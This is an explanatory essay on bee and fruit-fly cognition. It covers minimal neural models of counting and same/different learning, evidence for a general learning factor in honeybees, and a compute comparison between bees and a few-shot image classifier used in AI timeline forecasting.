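The model makes three testable predictions. If something delays a bee halfway through a card with four shapes, her count should fade. In the example, if it fell from 0.12 to 0.06, she would finish with 0.18 and register four shapes as three. Bees should also be unable to learn to choose the middle of three numbers, because the model scores each card separately and can only favour high or low scores. And because the model adds up changes in brightness, a bee that flies straight across a large ring should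 count it as two shapes.

Four neurons are enough only because the bee also finds the shapes, flies over each one and avoids going back to any she has already passed. Vasas and Chittka say that nobody fully understands how bees keep track of the shapes they have visited. An older model described by Skorupski and colleagues processes the whole image at once and needs 530 units to estimate up to five items. Flying over the shapes makes most of those units unnecessary, but controlling the flight also takes neurons.

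Even 530 neurons would be less than 0.1 per cent of a honeybee's brain. The exact number means little, because model neurons differ in what they can do. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* reduces the counter to a single, more complicated unit. Vasas and Chittka's units are simpler than real neurons and have none of their noise, and Vasas and Chittka suggest that a real brain might need tens of neurons for the same job.

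### How "same" can mean "familiar"

The smallest version of the model by Cope and colleagues has five units. Two represent the pictures, say a blue disc and a yellow one. Two others represent "go" and "no-go", and the model bee is likely to choose a picture when "go" is more active than "no-go". The fifth unit is inhibitory and can lower the activity of "go" and "no-go".

A picture that the model bee has just seen produces only 70 per cent as much activity as a new one. The inhibitory unit's threshold lies between these two levels, so it responds to new pictures but not to familiar ones. Training changes only how strongly the unit inhibits the "go" response.

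Suppose the sample is blue and the sugar is at the matching disc. If the bee chooses yellow, which is new, she gets no sugar, and the inhibition of "go" increases by 0.02. If she chooses blue, the inhibitory unit is inactive and the inhibition stays the same. After enough mistakes, she tends to avoid whatever is new. When the sugar is at the disc that differs from the sample, each correct choice reduces the inhibition by 0.01, and she learns to prefer whatever is new. The smaller steps help explain why the model learns "different" more slowly than "same".

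The researcher then replaces the discs with striped gratings. The inhibitory unit responds to the unfamiliar grating as it did to the unfamiliar disc, so the rule transfers without further training.

Cope and colleagues also built a full version of the model, with 144 input neurons, 5,000 Kenyon cells (the neurons in the mushroom bodies that encode memories), six inhibitory neurons and eight output neurons. It learns through two sets of connections. Those from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons store facts about particular things, such as which smell brings sugar. Those from the inhibitory neurons respond to the total activity of the Kenyon cells, whatever caused it. When the researchers switched off learning in the inhibitory connections, the model could no longer transfer "same" or "different" to new pictures.

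The full model also learned which of two smells brought sugar, and that two smells together brought sugar when neither did alone. Cope and colleagues think it could in theory learn to compare quantities, since a signal that measures total activity has many uses.

The modellers had to add the drop to 70 per cent by hand, however, because nobody knows what causes it in bees. They also gave each picture a separate set of eight input neurons, so the model never has to recognise one. Its test for sameness depends on a fading trace, so it fails after a long delay. Capuchin monkeys can match a sample however long ago they saw it, which suggests that they use a different mechanism.

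### Seeing by moving

In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) modelled the step that Cope and colleagues left out, how a picture is turned into signals that a bee can learn from. Their simulated bee flies sideways past a pattern at 0.1 metres a second and takes five overlapping snapshots. The model delays the signals from the earlier snapshots so that all five reach the next layer together. That layer has 50 neurons, modelled on those of the lobula, the third stage of visual processing in an insect's brain.

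The researchers first showed the network sequences of snapshots from 100 photographs of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward. Its connections adjusted until each of the 50 neurons responded mainly to edges at one angle moving in one direction. The researchers then used simulated rewards and punishments to train the network to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, a task that bumblebees can learn.

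Its success depended heavily on how it moved. It chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time when it scanned the lower half of each pattern, but only 60 to 63 per cent when it scanned the whole pattern. The bee sees more when it scans the whole pattern, but the two signs then activated many of the same neurons. It scored about 60 per cent when it stayed still and 70 per cent when it flew three times as fast. From 10 centimetres away it couldn't tell the patterns apart.

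The network also learned to tell two photographs of faces apart and, like real bees, failed when the researchers turned the photographs upside down. This bears on the dispute over whether bees process faces in a special way, because the network has no special mechanism for faces. In the lower half of an inverted photograph, it scans the forehead and hair instead of the mouth and chin it learned there.

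The network could still learn the faces with only 36 lobula neurons, but not with 16. Those 36 neurons depend on the rest of the network to recognise a face, because they receive signals that began in 5,625 simulated light receptors and pass them on to Kenyon cells, which do the learning. The model also didn't choose where to look, because the researchers set its path using the flights of real bumblebees from *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (MaBouDi, Richter and colleagues, 2025).

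The network failed to learn patterns with differently angled stripes in each of four quarters, which bees can learn. MaBouDi and colleagues think it would need longer, more flexible scans and a working memory to combine the quarters. The failure suggests that some of what bees do with patterns requires more processing than the simple version of the task.

### Switching off number in a fly

A model can show that a small circuit would be enough, but not that an animal has one. In fruit flies, researchers can block chosen neurons and see what the fly can no longer do. In *Numerical discrimination in Drosophila melanogaster* (2023), Bengochea, Sitt and colleagues put flies one at a time on a platform between two displays and measured how long they stayed near each display. When one display had two squares and the other had four, untrained flies spent about 64 per cent of that time near the four.

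The flies also preferred eight squares to six and twelve to nine, but not four to three, although the ratio is the same in all three pairs. The researchers think that flies estimate ratios, in which case they would be expected to prefer four to three as well. But the preferences for eight and twelve were slight, at 55 to 57 per cent, so the different result for four and three may be partly chance.

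Flies can learn to go against their preference for three squares over two. After one three-minute session in which they found sugar at a set of two squares but not at a set of three, they spent about 40 per cent of their time near the three, compared with 70 per cent for flies that had received only water.

Bengochea and colleagues then used a toxin to silence different groups of neurons. Flies still preferred the larger set when their mushroom bodies were silenced, or their central complex, a region that insects use for navigation. But silencing a type of lobula neuron called LC11 removed the preference for four squares over two. With stripes, it more than halved the preference for three over one and removed the preference for three over two. The flies could still see the stripes and walk towards them. Silencing another type, LC10a, also weakened the preference for three stripes over one,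 but the flies kept a preference in every test.

Bengochea and Hassan (2023) argue in *Numerosity as a visual property* that flies perceive number much as they perceive other visual features, because LC11 neurons are only three connections away from the eye. They match two of the four neurons in Vasas and Chittka's model to known fly cells that feed signals towards LC11. They also say that other circuits could explain the results, such as a neuron further on that fires only when several LC11 neurons are active at once. Nobody knows whether flies inspect objects one by one, as the model requires.

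The flies also may not have been using number. The researchers controlled for total dark area and display width, but when dark area is equal, the larger set has more edge. Honeybees may have followed that cue in the 2021 experiment. Bengochea and colleagues accept that flies need tests where number conflicts with other properties.

LC11 neurons also affect how flies respond to threats in a group. A fly freezes for less time at a threat when other flies are moving nearby. *Behavioral and neuronal underpinnings of safety in numbers in fruit flies* found that silencing LC11 made flies in groups of five freeze two to three and a half times as long, but made no difference to flies on their own. So these neurons seem to detect small moving things, and the fly uses that information for more than one purpose. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* similarly warns against looking for neurons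 devoted to number, because one insect neuron may respond to several properties depending on the situation.

### What a bee has that a fly lacks

If a fly can perceive number without using its mushroom bodies, a bee may be able to as well. It may instead need its large mushroom bodies to learn how to respond to number. A honeybee's mushroom bodies alone contain more than twice as many neurons as a fruit fly's whole brain. Bees may have become clever mainly by enlarging old circuits, without any new kind of algorithm.

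Extra Kenyon cells would help a bee remember more, which is useful to a forager that has to remember many flowers, places and routes. Each sight or smell activates only a small share of these cells, under 5 per cent in the scanning model, and the bee learns by changing the connections from the active cells. With more cells, it can store more combinations before they interfere with one another.

The models fit the idea that bee brains evolved mainly by enlarging old circuits. Cope and colleagues showed that a model of a circuit that already handled ordinary learning could also learn "same" and "different". Their model used 5,000 Kenyon cells, while a honeybee has around 340,000 neurons in its mushroom bodies. But showing that a familiar kind of circuit is sufficient doesn't show that bees use nothing else. None of the models covers stacking a ball under a flower or learning to open a two-step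 box by watching another bee.

### Does a tiny network make a feat narrow?

The models are good evidence that counting a few shapes and matching a sample take few neurons, and don't require a large brain or a cortex. It is much less clear that bees do these tasks the way the models do.

The four-neuron counter and the nine-neuron model of spatial frequency both reproduce the main results of the experiment on zero, though the first adds up pulses during a flight and the second measures how busy a picture looks. Their scores alone can't show which is right, or whether both are wrong, but evidence about learning speed and brain activity can help. For example, Cope and colleagues describe an earlier model, built for robots, that also passes the test of "same" and "different" but learns in three trials, much faster than real bees. Its Kenyon cells respond more to a repeated stimulus, whereas those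 of real bees respond less.

If Vasas and Chittka are right about every connection, though, counting would take four neurons, and a bee's brain would have room for 200,000 circuits of that size. If evolution had fixed them all in advance, the bee would have many narrow skills and no general ability. But evolution can't have prepared bees to leave cards with four black shapes and land on cards with two. The bee in the example learned that rule through sugar rewards, while the researchers chose the model's connection strengths and threshold themselves.

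A solution can be much simpler than the process that found it. A good programmer may take all day to write a ten-line program, and we can't judge from its length what else that person could write. Similarly, we can infer little from a four-neuron counter about how general a bee's learning is. We would need to know how the bee came to use that circuit for counting, and how many other circuits it could set up in the same way.

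Bees already inspect flowers closely and have neurons that respond to edges, so training might only have had to link a high or low score to landing. Such learning would be flexible, but only within the range of signals that the bee's brain already produces. Similarly, the model of "same" and "different" can learn to seek or avoid novelty because it already has a signal for novelty, but it cannot create new signals.

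Each model also does only a small part of what a bee does. Cope and colleagues' network has no vision, and the scanning network doesn't store a sample. A bee sees and remembers with one brain, while flying, and then finds its way home. Adding up the neurons in separate models doesn't give the number a bee needs, because the total leaves out whatever selects the right circuit at the right moment.

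### What a wiring diagram could settle

A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. The connectome of a female fruit fly's brain covers about 140,000 neurons, which *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts into 8,453 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a newer connectome that covers a male's whole central nervous system. A honeybee's brain has nearly six times as many neurons as the female fly's. Work on bees has concentrated on particular regions. For example, in *Building a connectome of the insect brain's navigational center*, Gillet (2026) studied the central complex in insects including a sweat bee.

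A full wiring diagram of a bee's brain could rule out some models. Cope and colleagues' model requires inhibitory neurons that collect signals from many Kenyon cells and connect directly to the output neurons. These neurons do reach the right region, but the model would be wrong if they didn't connect to the output neurons there. Vasas and Chittka's model requires two memory circuits that receive the same input at different strengths and have opposite effects on a third neuron. Researchers could look for that arrangement, but finding it wouldn't prove that bees use it to count.

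The diagram would also show how much circuitry the bee's skills could share. One learning system could serve many tasks if signals about colour, pattern and smell all reach the same Kenyon cells and output neurons. If those signals stay in separate compartments with separate outputs, the bee would look more like a collection of specialised systems.

A wiring diagram of a bee's brain would not show which neurons are active while the bee solves a problem. Researchers linked LC11 neurons to number by silencing them in living flies, and the tools for doing that are much less developed in bees. A diagram of one untrained bee also would not show what training changes. Researchers would have to compare several trained bees with several untrained ones, because even fruit flies differ somewhat from one another in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect.

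## Is a bee's intelligence general or a set of separate skills?

Researchers can so far judge whether a bee's intelligence is general only from its behaviour, and people interpret the same behaviour differently. Some think that bees, like every animal except humans, have narrow intelligence. Others think that bees have general intelligence but are not very bright. A third view, between these two, is that bees have a general ability to learn, which works through specialised senses and instincts. A wiring diagram of the bee brain may one day show how much circuitry a bee's skills share.

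### Hives and dams

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) argue that a bee's intelligence is narrow. A bee builds hives but not dams, and a beaver builds dams but can't learn to build a hive. A person who watches them can learn to do both, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky call "a unique ability among biological lifeforms". They thought the AI of the time was narrow in the same way as every living thing except humans. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but couldn't play draughts.

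Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim only that human intelligence applies far more widely than any other animal's. Their best example is the Moon landing, since none of our ancestors had to cope with a vacuum. They accept that people do some mental tasks better than others, and that it is debatable whether human intelligence is truly general.

Hives and dams are a poor test of learning, though, because building is largely instinctive in both bees and beavers. A beaver also lacks the glands that honeybees use to make wax for comb, and no bee could carry a log. Bumblebees have learned to pull strings after watching another bee do it, although pulling strings is no more natural for a bee than building a dam.

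The argument is stronger when applied to what bees have learned in laboratories. In nearly every task in the famous experiments, the bee had to find, choose or move something to get sugar. Nobody has taught a bee a skill as far from foraging as dam-building is from hive-building. But hardly anyone has tried, so this is as much a gap in the evidence as a sign of a limit in bees.

### General but not very bright

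On another view, generality and intelligence are separate. Someone with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but no more general, because the child can already learn about any subject. Supporters of this view think that people differ from animals in much the same way. In any surroundings, including ones its ancestors never met, an animal constantly predicts what it will sense next, acts on the prediction and learns when it is wrong. On this view, a bee's intelligence is general, but the bee may be unable to learn very much, or anything very complicated.

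The best support for this view is the variety of things bees have learned, from matching smells to stopping after the third tent. The view also fits Chittka and Niven's suggestion that bigger brains mostly contain more copies of the same circuits.

The view that bees are weak but general learners is hard to test because any failure can be blamed on weakness. In one experiment, bees failed to tell four items from six, which could reflect a limited memory or the lack of a general idea of number. To make the view testable, its supporters have to say which failures more memory or practice would fix. A weak but general learner should manage the easy version of every kind of task and fail the hard versions. A learner is not general if it can't learn even the easiest version of some kind of task that its senses and body allow.

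### General learning through specialised parts

*Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* (Finke, Scheiner and colleagues, 2023) describes a mixed view that the neurobiologists Menzel and Giurfa proposed for honeybees. Some learning about smells happens in parts of the brain that deal only with smell. Other learning needs the mushroom bodies, which receive signals from several senses and so could serve many kinds of task.

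Experiments that disable the mushroom bodies support this division. In these experiments, a bee can still learn which of two smells brings sugar, but it can't learn to reverse that choice when the sugar moves to the other smell. It also can't learn that each of two smells brings sugar on its own but the two together don't.

Movement may divide in a similar way. Strang (2018), in *Behavioural Flexibility in Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)*, found that bees switched between two tasks only by changing how often they used each movement that worked. She concluded that bumblebees combine inborn movements with learned associations when they forage. If so, a bee can learn when to use a movement much more easily than it can learn a new one.

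The mixed view can also explain why the Pennsylvania paper wasps learn colours and odours normally but not faces. But it can explain almost any result after the fact, so it is useful only when someone says in advance which skills should share a learning system.

### One factor behind three scores

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same bee on several tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024), a single statistical factor accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists call this the general cognitive factor, or *g*, and researchers have found something similar in mice and some birds.

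Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, looked for such a factor in scores that Finke and colleagues had published. Finke's team had trained 33 free-flying honeybees with colours and a separate group of 22 with smells. Each bee spent six to eight hours on three problems:

- **Simple choice:** one colour or smell had sugar and another had quinine.
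- **Reversal:** the sugar and the quinine swapped places.
- **Negative patterning:** two stimuli, such as a pink checkerboard and a blue one, each brought sugar, but a pink-and-blue checkerboard brought only water. A bee that simply added up what it knew about pink and blue would expect even more sugar from the combination, so it had to treat the combination as something different.

Each bee's score was its percentage of correct choices in unrewarded tests. The table gives the correlations between scores.

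| Pair of problems | Colours | Smells |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choice and reversal | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Simple choice and negative patterning | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Reversal and negative patterning | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Factor analysis checks whether a few hidden quantities could account for a set of correlations. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found one factor in each group, which explained 46.8 per cent of the variation in the colour scores and 52.3 per cent in the smell scores. They think this may be the first formal demonstration of a general cognitive factor in an invertebrate, and stress that other researchers need to replicate it.

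Finke and colleagues, who collected the data, had read it differently. They emphasised the last row of the table, where neither correlation was statistically significant. They found the same result in two more experiments, in which 140 and 89 harnessed bees stuck out their tongues for sugar. They suggested that bees may specialise in particular kinds of learning, though they allowed that noise and small samples might be hiding a small general factor.

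They may have been slightly too cautious. Reversal and negative patterning were positively correlated in all four experiments, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.25. The average, weighted by the number of bees, is 0.19. If there were no link, an average that far from zero would turn up only about 3 per cent of the time. There is probably a link, but it is weak, because one score accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

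### What three tasks can show

The general-factor reading has a bigger problem, which is that three tasks are too few to test it. The analysis gives each task a loading, which is the correlation between that task and the supposed factor. Multiplying two tasks' loadings should give the correlation between the tasks. In the colour group, the loadings are 0.94 for the simple choice, 0.56 for reversal and 0.45 for negative patterning:

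0.94 × 0.56 = 0.53  
0.94 × 0.45 = 0.42  
0.56 × 0.45 = 0.25

These match the colour column of the table exactly, but the match is not evidence that a single factor exists. The analysis has three loadings to adjust and only three correlations to match, so it can fit most sets of three positive correlations.

The smell scores fit even less well. An exact match would require a loading of about 1.2 for the simple choice, but a loading here is a correlation and can't be higher than 1. The published loading is 0.997, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between reversal and negative patterning instead of the observed 0.19. With about 20 bees, chance could easily cause such a mismatch, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely heavily on the figure of 52.3 per cent.

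The square of a task's loading is the share of that task's variation that the factor explains. This share is 89 per cent for the simple choice with colours and 99 per cent with smells, but only 20 to 36 per cent for the harder problems. The "general" factor is therefore nearly the same as the score on the easiest task. A more modest description is that bees that quickly learn where the sugar is do somewhat better on harder problems that also depend on learning this.

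Because the colour and smell groups contained different bees, the analysis can't show whether a bee that is good with colours is also good with smells. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evidence of cognitive specialization in an insect*, Finke, Baracchi and colleagues (2021) gave 18 bees both a smell task and a visual task with black patterns. The correlation between the two scores was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few bees, the true figure could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 0.7. Another 18 bees learned a simple choice between patterns and a harder rule about whether two discs were stacked or side by side, and the correlation between those scores was 0.64.

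Bees that are good at one visual task tend to be good at another, but it is unclear whether this carries over to smell. According to Finke and colleagues, Muller and Chittka found in 2012 that individual bumblebees performed consistently across sight and smell, but Smith and Raine found no such link in 2014. Some evidence from honeybees suggests a trade-off. The thesis *Living in the slow or fast lane* reports that foragers good at learning landmarks tended to be worse at learning smells.

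### Good at everything tested, or able to learn anything?

Even a clear factor covering every sense wouldn't show that a bee can learn a wide range of things. The invented scores below show the percentage of correct choices by three bees from each of two imaginary species, on tasks where guessing gives 50.

| Bee | Colours | Smells | Patterns | Routes | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, bee 1 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 50 | 50 |
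| Species A, bee 2 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 50 | 50 |
| Species A, bee 3 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Species B, bee 1 | 85 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 65 |
| Species B, bee 2 | 70 | 80 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Species B, bee 3 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 70 | 75 |

In species A, the bee that is best with colours is also best with smells and patterns, so a factor analysis of those tasks would find one strong factor. But no bee in the species can learn routes or numbers. Adding those two tasks wouldn't weaken the factor, because every bee would get the same score on them, and factor analysis uses only differences between individuals.

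All three bees of species B can learn all five tasks, so their species has the wider range. But each bee averages 75, and a bee that does well on one task is no more likely to do well on another, so an analysis would show no general factor.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is about the range of tasks an animal can do, whereas Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues measured how strongly bees' scores on different tasks were correlated. They cite a human figure of 45.9 per cent from a large meta-analysis, just below both of their figures for bees. If the size of the factor measured range, honeybees would therefore be slightly more general than people.

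The choice of tasks also affects the result. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* reports that wild magpies' scores on three tasks, including spatial memory and judging quantity, shared one component that explained 41 per cent of the variation. Their scores on a fourth task, learning by watching another bird, did not load on that component. A researcher who had used only the first three tasks might have thought that the component covered everything a magpie can learn.

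### Why good scores might go together

Health is one possible cause of the shared factor. A sick or old bee might do badly on every test, whether or not bees have general intelligence. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues similarly argue that in an animal whose brain has few types of cell, a virus or mutation that harms one type could affect every kind of learning, so the shared factor might partly reflect the general condition of the brain.

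A bee that wants sugar more might try harder at every task rewarded with sugar. Finke and colleagues reduced differences in motivation by keeping only bees that returned within ten minutes. They also argued that motivation would have produced positive correlations across all three problems, which they said they didn't find. But the correlations were all positive, though some were weak, so motivation remains a possible explanation.

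Junca, Garnery and Sandoz (2019), in *Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees*, show how much a bee's learning can depend on the reward. They taught 226 honeybees that one smell meant sugar and another meant a burst of heat. They also measured how strongly each bee reacted to sugar alone and to heat alone. The main factor, which accounted for 45.6 per cent of the variation, was that bees that responded well to sugar and learned well with it tended to respond and learn poorly with heat.

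That figure is almost as large as the 46.8 per cent for the supposed general factor, but it measures a bias towards one kind of outcome. A second factor, with 27.5 per cent, separated bees that responded a lot to everything from bees that responded little. This factor need not reflect general ability, because the learning score counted only responses to the smell that predicted sugar or heat, so a bee that responded readily to any smell would also have scored well.

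A shared factor can appear even when no single cause affects every task. Suppose that bees vary in three unrelated abilities: seeing fine differences, remembering for a few seconds, and holding back from landing. One task depends equally on seeing and memory, another on memory and restraint, and a third on seeing and restraint. Any two tasks share one of their two abilities, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A factor analysis would then produce one factor that explains 50 per cent of the variation.

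### Teaching one bee many things

To test the range of a bee's abilities, researchers must teach one bee many unrelated tasks in turn. They could also measure savings, the percentage by which earlier learning reduces the number of trials the bee needs to learn a new task. If inexperienced bees need 60 trials to learn a task and an experienced bee needs 45, the saving is 25 per cent.

The little evidence that exists shows that learning one problem hardly helps bees learn the next one faster. In 2021, Finke and colleagues gave 17 bees a new pair of black patterns on each of three successive days, with 15 training visits a day. They expected the bees to learn faster as they got used to the apparatus, but average test scores were 76, 76 and 72 per cent. Three problems may be too few for a bee to pick up the general idea, but these were nearly identical, which should have made it as easy as possible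 for earlier learning to help.

Bumblebees get better at reversals when the reward switches back and forth between two options many times. In *Bumblebees Are More Flexible Than We Knew*, Strang, who ran such an experiment, writes that they can adapt to changes but need time. The improvement is narrow, because the same two options return each time.

Earlier learning can also lead bees to choose wrongly. In *Honey Bees Can Use Sequence Learning to Predict Rewards*, sugar alternated between two patterns from one visit to the next. A bee that had learned the rule would have been right nearly every time, but between visits 25 and 32, about 61 per cent of the bees' first landings were correct. The researchers think memories of the previous visit interfered with the new choice.

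These results fit the mixed view best. Bees can learn many things, but what they learn seems to apply only to similar tasks. The general-but-weak view could still be right if bees can learn a wide range of tasks but are poor at learning how to learn. The narrow view needs evidence that bees can't learn unrelated tasks, and so far researchers have mostly not tested this.

A better experiment would give each bee perhaps ten tasks in random order, including learning colours, smells, routes and numbers, and moving an object. Some tasks should offer a reward other than sugar, such as escape from heat. A control group would spend the same amount of time collecting sugar in the same apparatus without having to learn anything. This group is important because, as *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)* points out, foraging experience may simply encourage a bee to keep trying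 when a task is difficult.

If bees' intelligence is narrow, they should learn the tasks that resemble foraging and fail the rest however long they practise. If it is general but weak, they should learn an easy version of all ten tasks. On the mixed view, they should learn whatever their senses can detect and their bodies can do, and learning one task should speed up learning another mainly when both use the same sense. A bee that learned all ten at the same slow speed would still have a kind of general intelligence, even if learning one task didn't help it learn the next.

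In *Cognitive tasks could be biased towards generalists* (2025), Kashetsky, Raine and Forrest tried to compare learning in wild bee species that visit many kinds of flower with learning in species that visit few. They couldn't answer their main question because so many bees, especially the specialists, wouldn't take part. Foraging honeybees are more cooperative, but they don't live long. Finke's team stopped at three days partly because it expected some to die naturally, so an experimenter with ten tasks would have to teach them quickly.

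## How do bees and machines compare on the same task?

Nobody has measured how wide a range of things a bee can learn, so it is hard to compare a bee's overall ability with a machine's. It is easier to compare how well each does a task that both have done, and how much computation each uses. guicost made this kind of comparison in December 2020, as an intern at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to test Cotra's forecast of transformative AI.

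If bees and machines do equally well with similar amounts of computation, that supports Cotra's use of brains as a guide. If machines need much less, they might also match a person while using much less computation than a human brain, and transformative AI could arrive sooner.

### Flowers, stems and landscapes

The bee results in this comparison come from a 2004 experiment at the Australian National University. A honeybee entered a maze through a hole in a sample picture. From the next chamber, she could see four pictures through a transparent wall: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. She then flew in and landed on one of them. The correct picture had sugar behind it.

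At first the correct picture was identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. They did just as well with two new sets of pictures, at 62 and 61 per cent.

In a harder test, the sample was still one of the training pictures, but none of the four options was identical to it. A bee that had just seen one star-shaped flower had to choose a different star-shaped flower, often in another colour. Ten bees took each version of this test and were again right about 60 per cent of the time, even with a set of pictures they had never seen.

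In a separate Y-maze, bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, scoring 63 to 78 per cent, so they weren't just mixing up pictures of the same kind. They could also match a coloured sample to grey pictures, which shows that colour wasn't essential. The sugar stayed in place during the tests, but the bees weren't smelling it, because they chose at random when all the pictures were identical.

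A bee could pass the test without knowing what a flower or a landscape is. She had learned to choose the picture that matched the sample, and when none matched exactly, she could choose the most similar one. For example, the landscapes all had blue sky above darker ground, and the round flowers shared a shape. The researchers thought the bees probably combined several such features, and accepted that this might be simpler than how people categorise things.

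### The machine's version

Computer scientists call this kind of problem few-shot learning, because the program gets only a few examples of each category. guicost compared the bees with a program from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). In this program, a neural network called a ResNet-12 turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its features. A much simpler classifier then uses the lists from the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories, and sorts new pictures by which side of the boundaries they fall on.

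The program's pictures were 32 by 32 pixels. That is a reasonable match for the bees, because a bee in the middle chamber saw each picture at an estimated resolution of only about 20 by 20. The program got one example from each of five categories and then classified new pictures correctly 72.8 per cent of the time.

Choosing among five options is harder than choosing among four, so guicost calculated that the bees' 60 per cent was equivalent to about 55 per cent on a five-way task. The program therefore did better than the bees, although the bees' pictures may have been harder to sort, since two of the four categories were flowers. The program was the weakest on the list guicost consulted, and guicost chose it because its score was closest to the bees'. The best programs reached about 90 per cent.

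### How much computation does a bee use?

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Brains don't do arithmetic in this way, so guicost asked how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to imitate a bee's brain well enough to do the same tasks. The answer relies on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimates for human neurons, on the assumption that a bee's neurons are similar:

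- A bee has about 1 billion synapses. If each passes on 0.3 signals a second and each signal takes 10 FLOP to imitate, the synapses need 3 billion FLOP/s.
- A bee has about 1 million neurons. If it takes 10,000 FLOP/s to work out when each one fires, the neurons need 10 billion FLOP/s.
- The total is 13 billion FLOP/s. The mushroom bodies contain about a third of the neurons, so their share is about 4 billion.
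- If a bee takes 5 seconds to choose a picture, her mushroom bodies use 20 billion FLOP.

guicost estimated that the program needs about 20 million FLOP to classify a picture. On these figures, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computation as the machine and gets a slightly worse score.

The 5-second figure is a guess. Ten bees made about two visits each during the ten-minute tests, which allows about 30 seconds per visit, and choosing a picture must take less time than that. MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) timed such choices directly in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*. They trained 20 honeybees on coloured discs and filmed them hovering in front of each disc before accepting or rejecting it. Correct choices took 0.6 seconds on average and wrong ones 1.2 seconds, according to Scientific American.

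If the bee decided in half a second, her total would fall to 2 billion FLOP and the ratio to 100. Half a second is probably too short for the picture task, because colours are easier to tell apart than pictures and a bee may have to look at several pictures before she chooses. If she spent 0.6 seconds on each of the four pictures, she would take 2.4 seconds.

### A mistake on the machine's side

The compute figure for the program is less accurate than the guess about time. guicost estimated it by scaling down the compute of a different network, ResNet-18, to account for fewer layers and smaller pictures. guicost writes that working from the program's actual design would probably be more accurate, but didn't know how to do that.

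The program needs about 1 billion FLOP per picture, roughly 50 times the original estimate. Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024), in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, report that a ResNet-12 needs 525 million multiply-and-add steps for a picture of this size, and each step counts as two FLOP. The layer sizes that Lee and colleagues give for their own network work out at about 523 million steps. The scaling went wrong because a ResNet-18 shrinks the picture almost immediately, while this ResNet-12 does a lot of work on it at full size and has wider layers.

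| Time the bee takes | Bee's computation | Ratio if the program uses 20 million FLOP | Ratio if it uses 1 billion FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 billion FLOP | 1,000 | 20 |
| Half a second | 2 billion FLOP | 100 | 2 |

The estimate for the bee should also include its optic lobes, because the program's total includes the computation it uses for vision. Adding them would more than double the bee's computation and every ratio in the table.

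The uncertainty about neurons is larger than any of these corrections. Carlsmith's estimates of the computation needed to work out when one neuron fires range from 100 to 1 million FLOP/s. Using all his lowest figures, a bee's mushroom bodies would use a third as much computation in 5 seconds as the program does, and using all his highest, more than 1,700 times as much. We can't tell from this comparison which is more efficient, but a ratio of 1,000 is no longer a sensible central estimate.

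### One job or many

Rohin Shah, summarising the study for his *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that bees use their eyes for much more than classifying pictures. A program built for one job should need less computation than a brain that evolved to do many, so the comparison was unfair to bees. Shah accepted that transformative AI might also be narrower than a person, but he expected that gap to be much smaller than the one between a bee and a picture classifier. He roughly guessed that the ratio of 1,000 should be divided by 50, to give 20.

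That is also the corrected ratio for a 5-second choice, but Shah reached it for a different reason. If both arguments are right, both reductions apply. Dividing 20 by 50 gives 0.4, which would make the machine less efficient than the bee. Including the optic lobes brings the ratio back to about 1.

Another way to allow for a brain's other jobs is to use an estimate from Carlsmith, who guessed that people use between 0.3 and 10 per cent of their visual cortex to classify images. If bees use the same share of their mushroom bodies, a 5-second choice takes between 60 million and 2 billion FLOP. The program's 1 billion FLOP is within that range.

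Shah also suggested that bees might know the right answer more often than they choose it. A bee might recognise the correct picture 90 per cent of the time but sometimes want to do something else. This is plausible because the 2004 experiment didn't punish mistakes. In the 2010 experiment by Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, bees told very similar colours apart only if they had tasted quinine after mistakes in training.

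### Learning the task in the first place

The comparison so far counts only the computation used to make a choice. Another commenter objected that most of a network's computation goes into training it, and that including training would bring the machine's total closer to the bee's.

A rough calculation supports the objection. Lee and colleagues trained their network on 60,000 practice tasks, each with 30 pictures to classify. Training on a picture takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust the network's connections. Training took more than 5 quadrillion FLOP in total. A bee that made 80 training visits of 30 seconds each would have used about 10 trillion FLOP, according to the original estimate for her mushroom bodies. By this measure, the machine used more than 500 times as much computation as the bee.

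But the network began with random connections, while evolution had already shaped the bee's brain for finding flowers. The bee may also have foraged for days before she entered the maze. The network's training corresponds partly to the bee's lessons and partly to the evolution of her eyes and brain, and nobody knows how to divide it between them. guicost suspected that a bee's learning during her lifetime is more like a language model's learning from the text it is given than like the training that produced the model.

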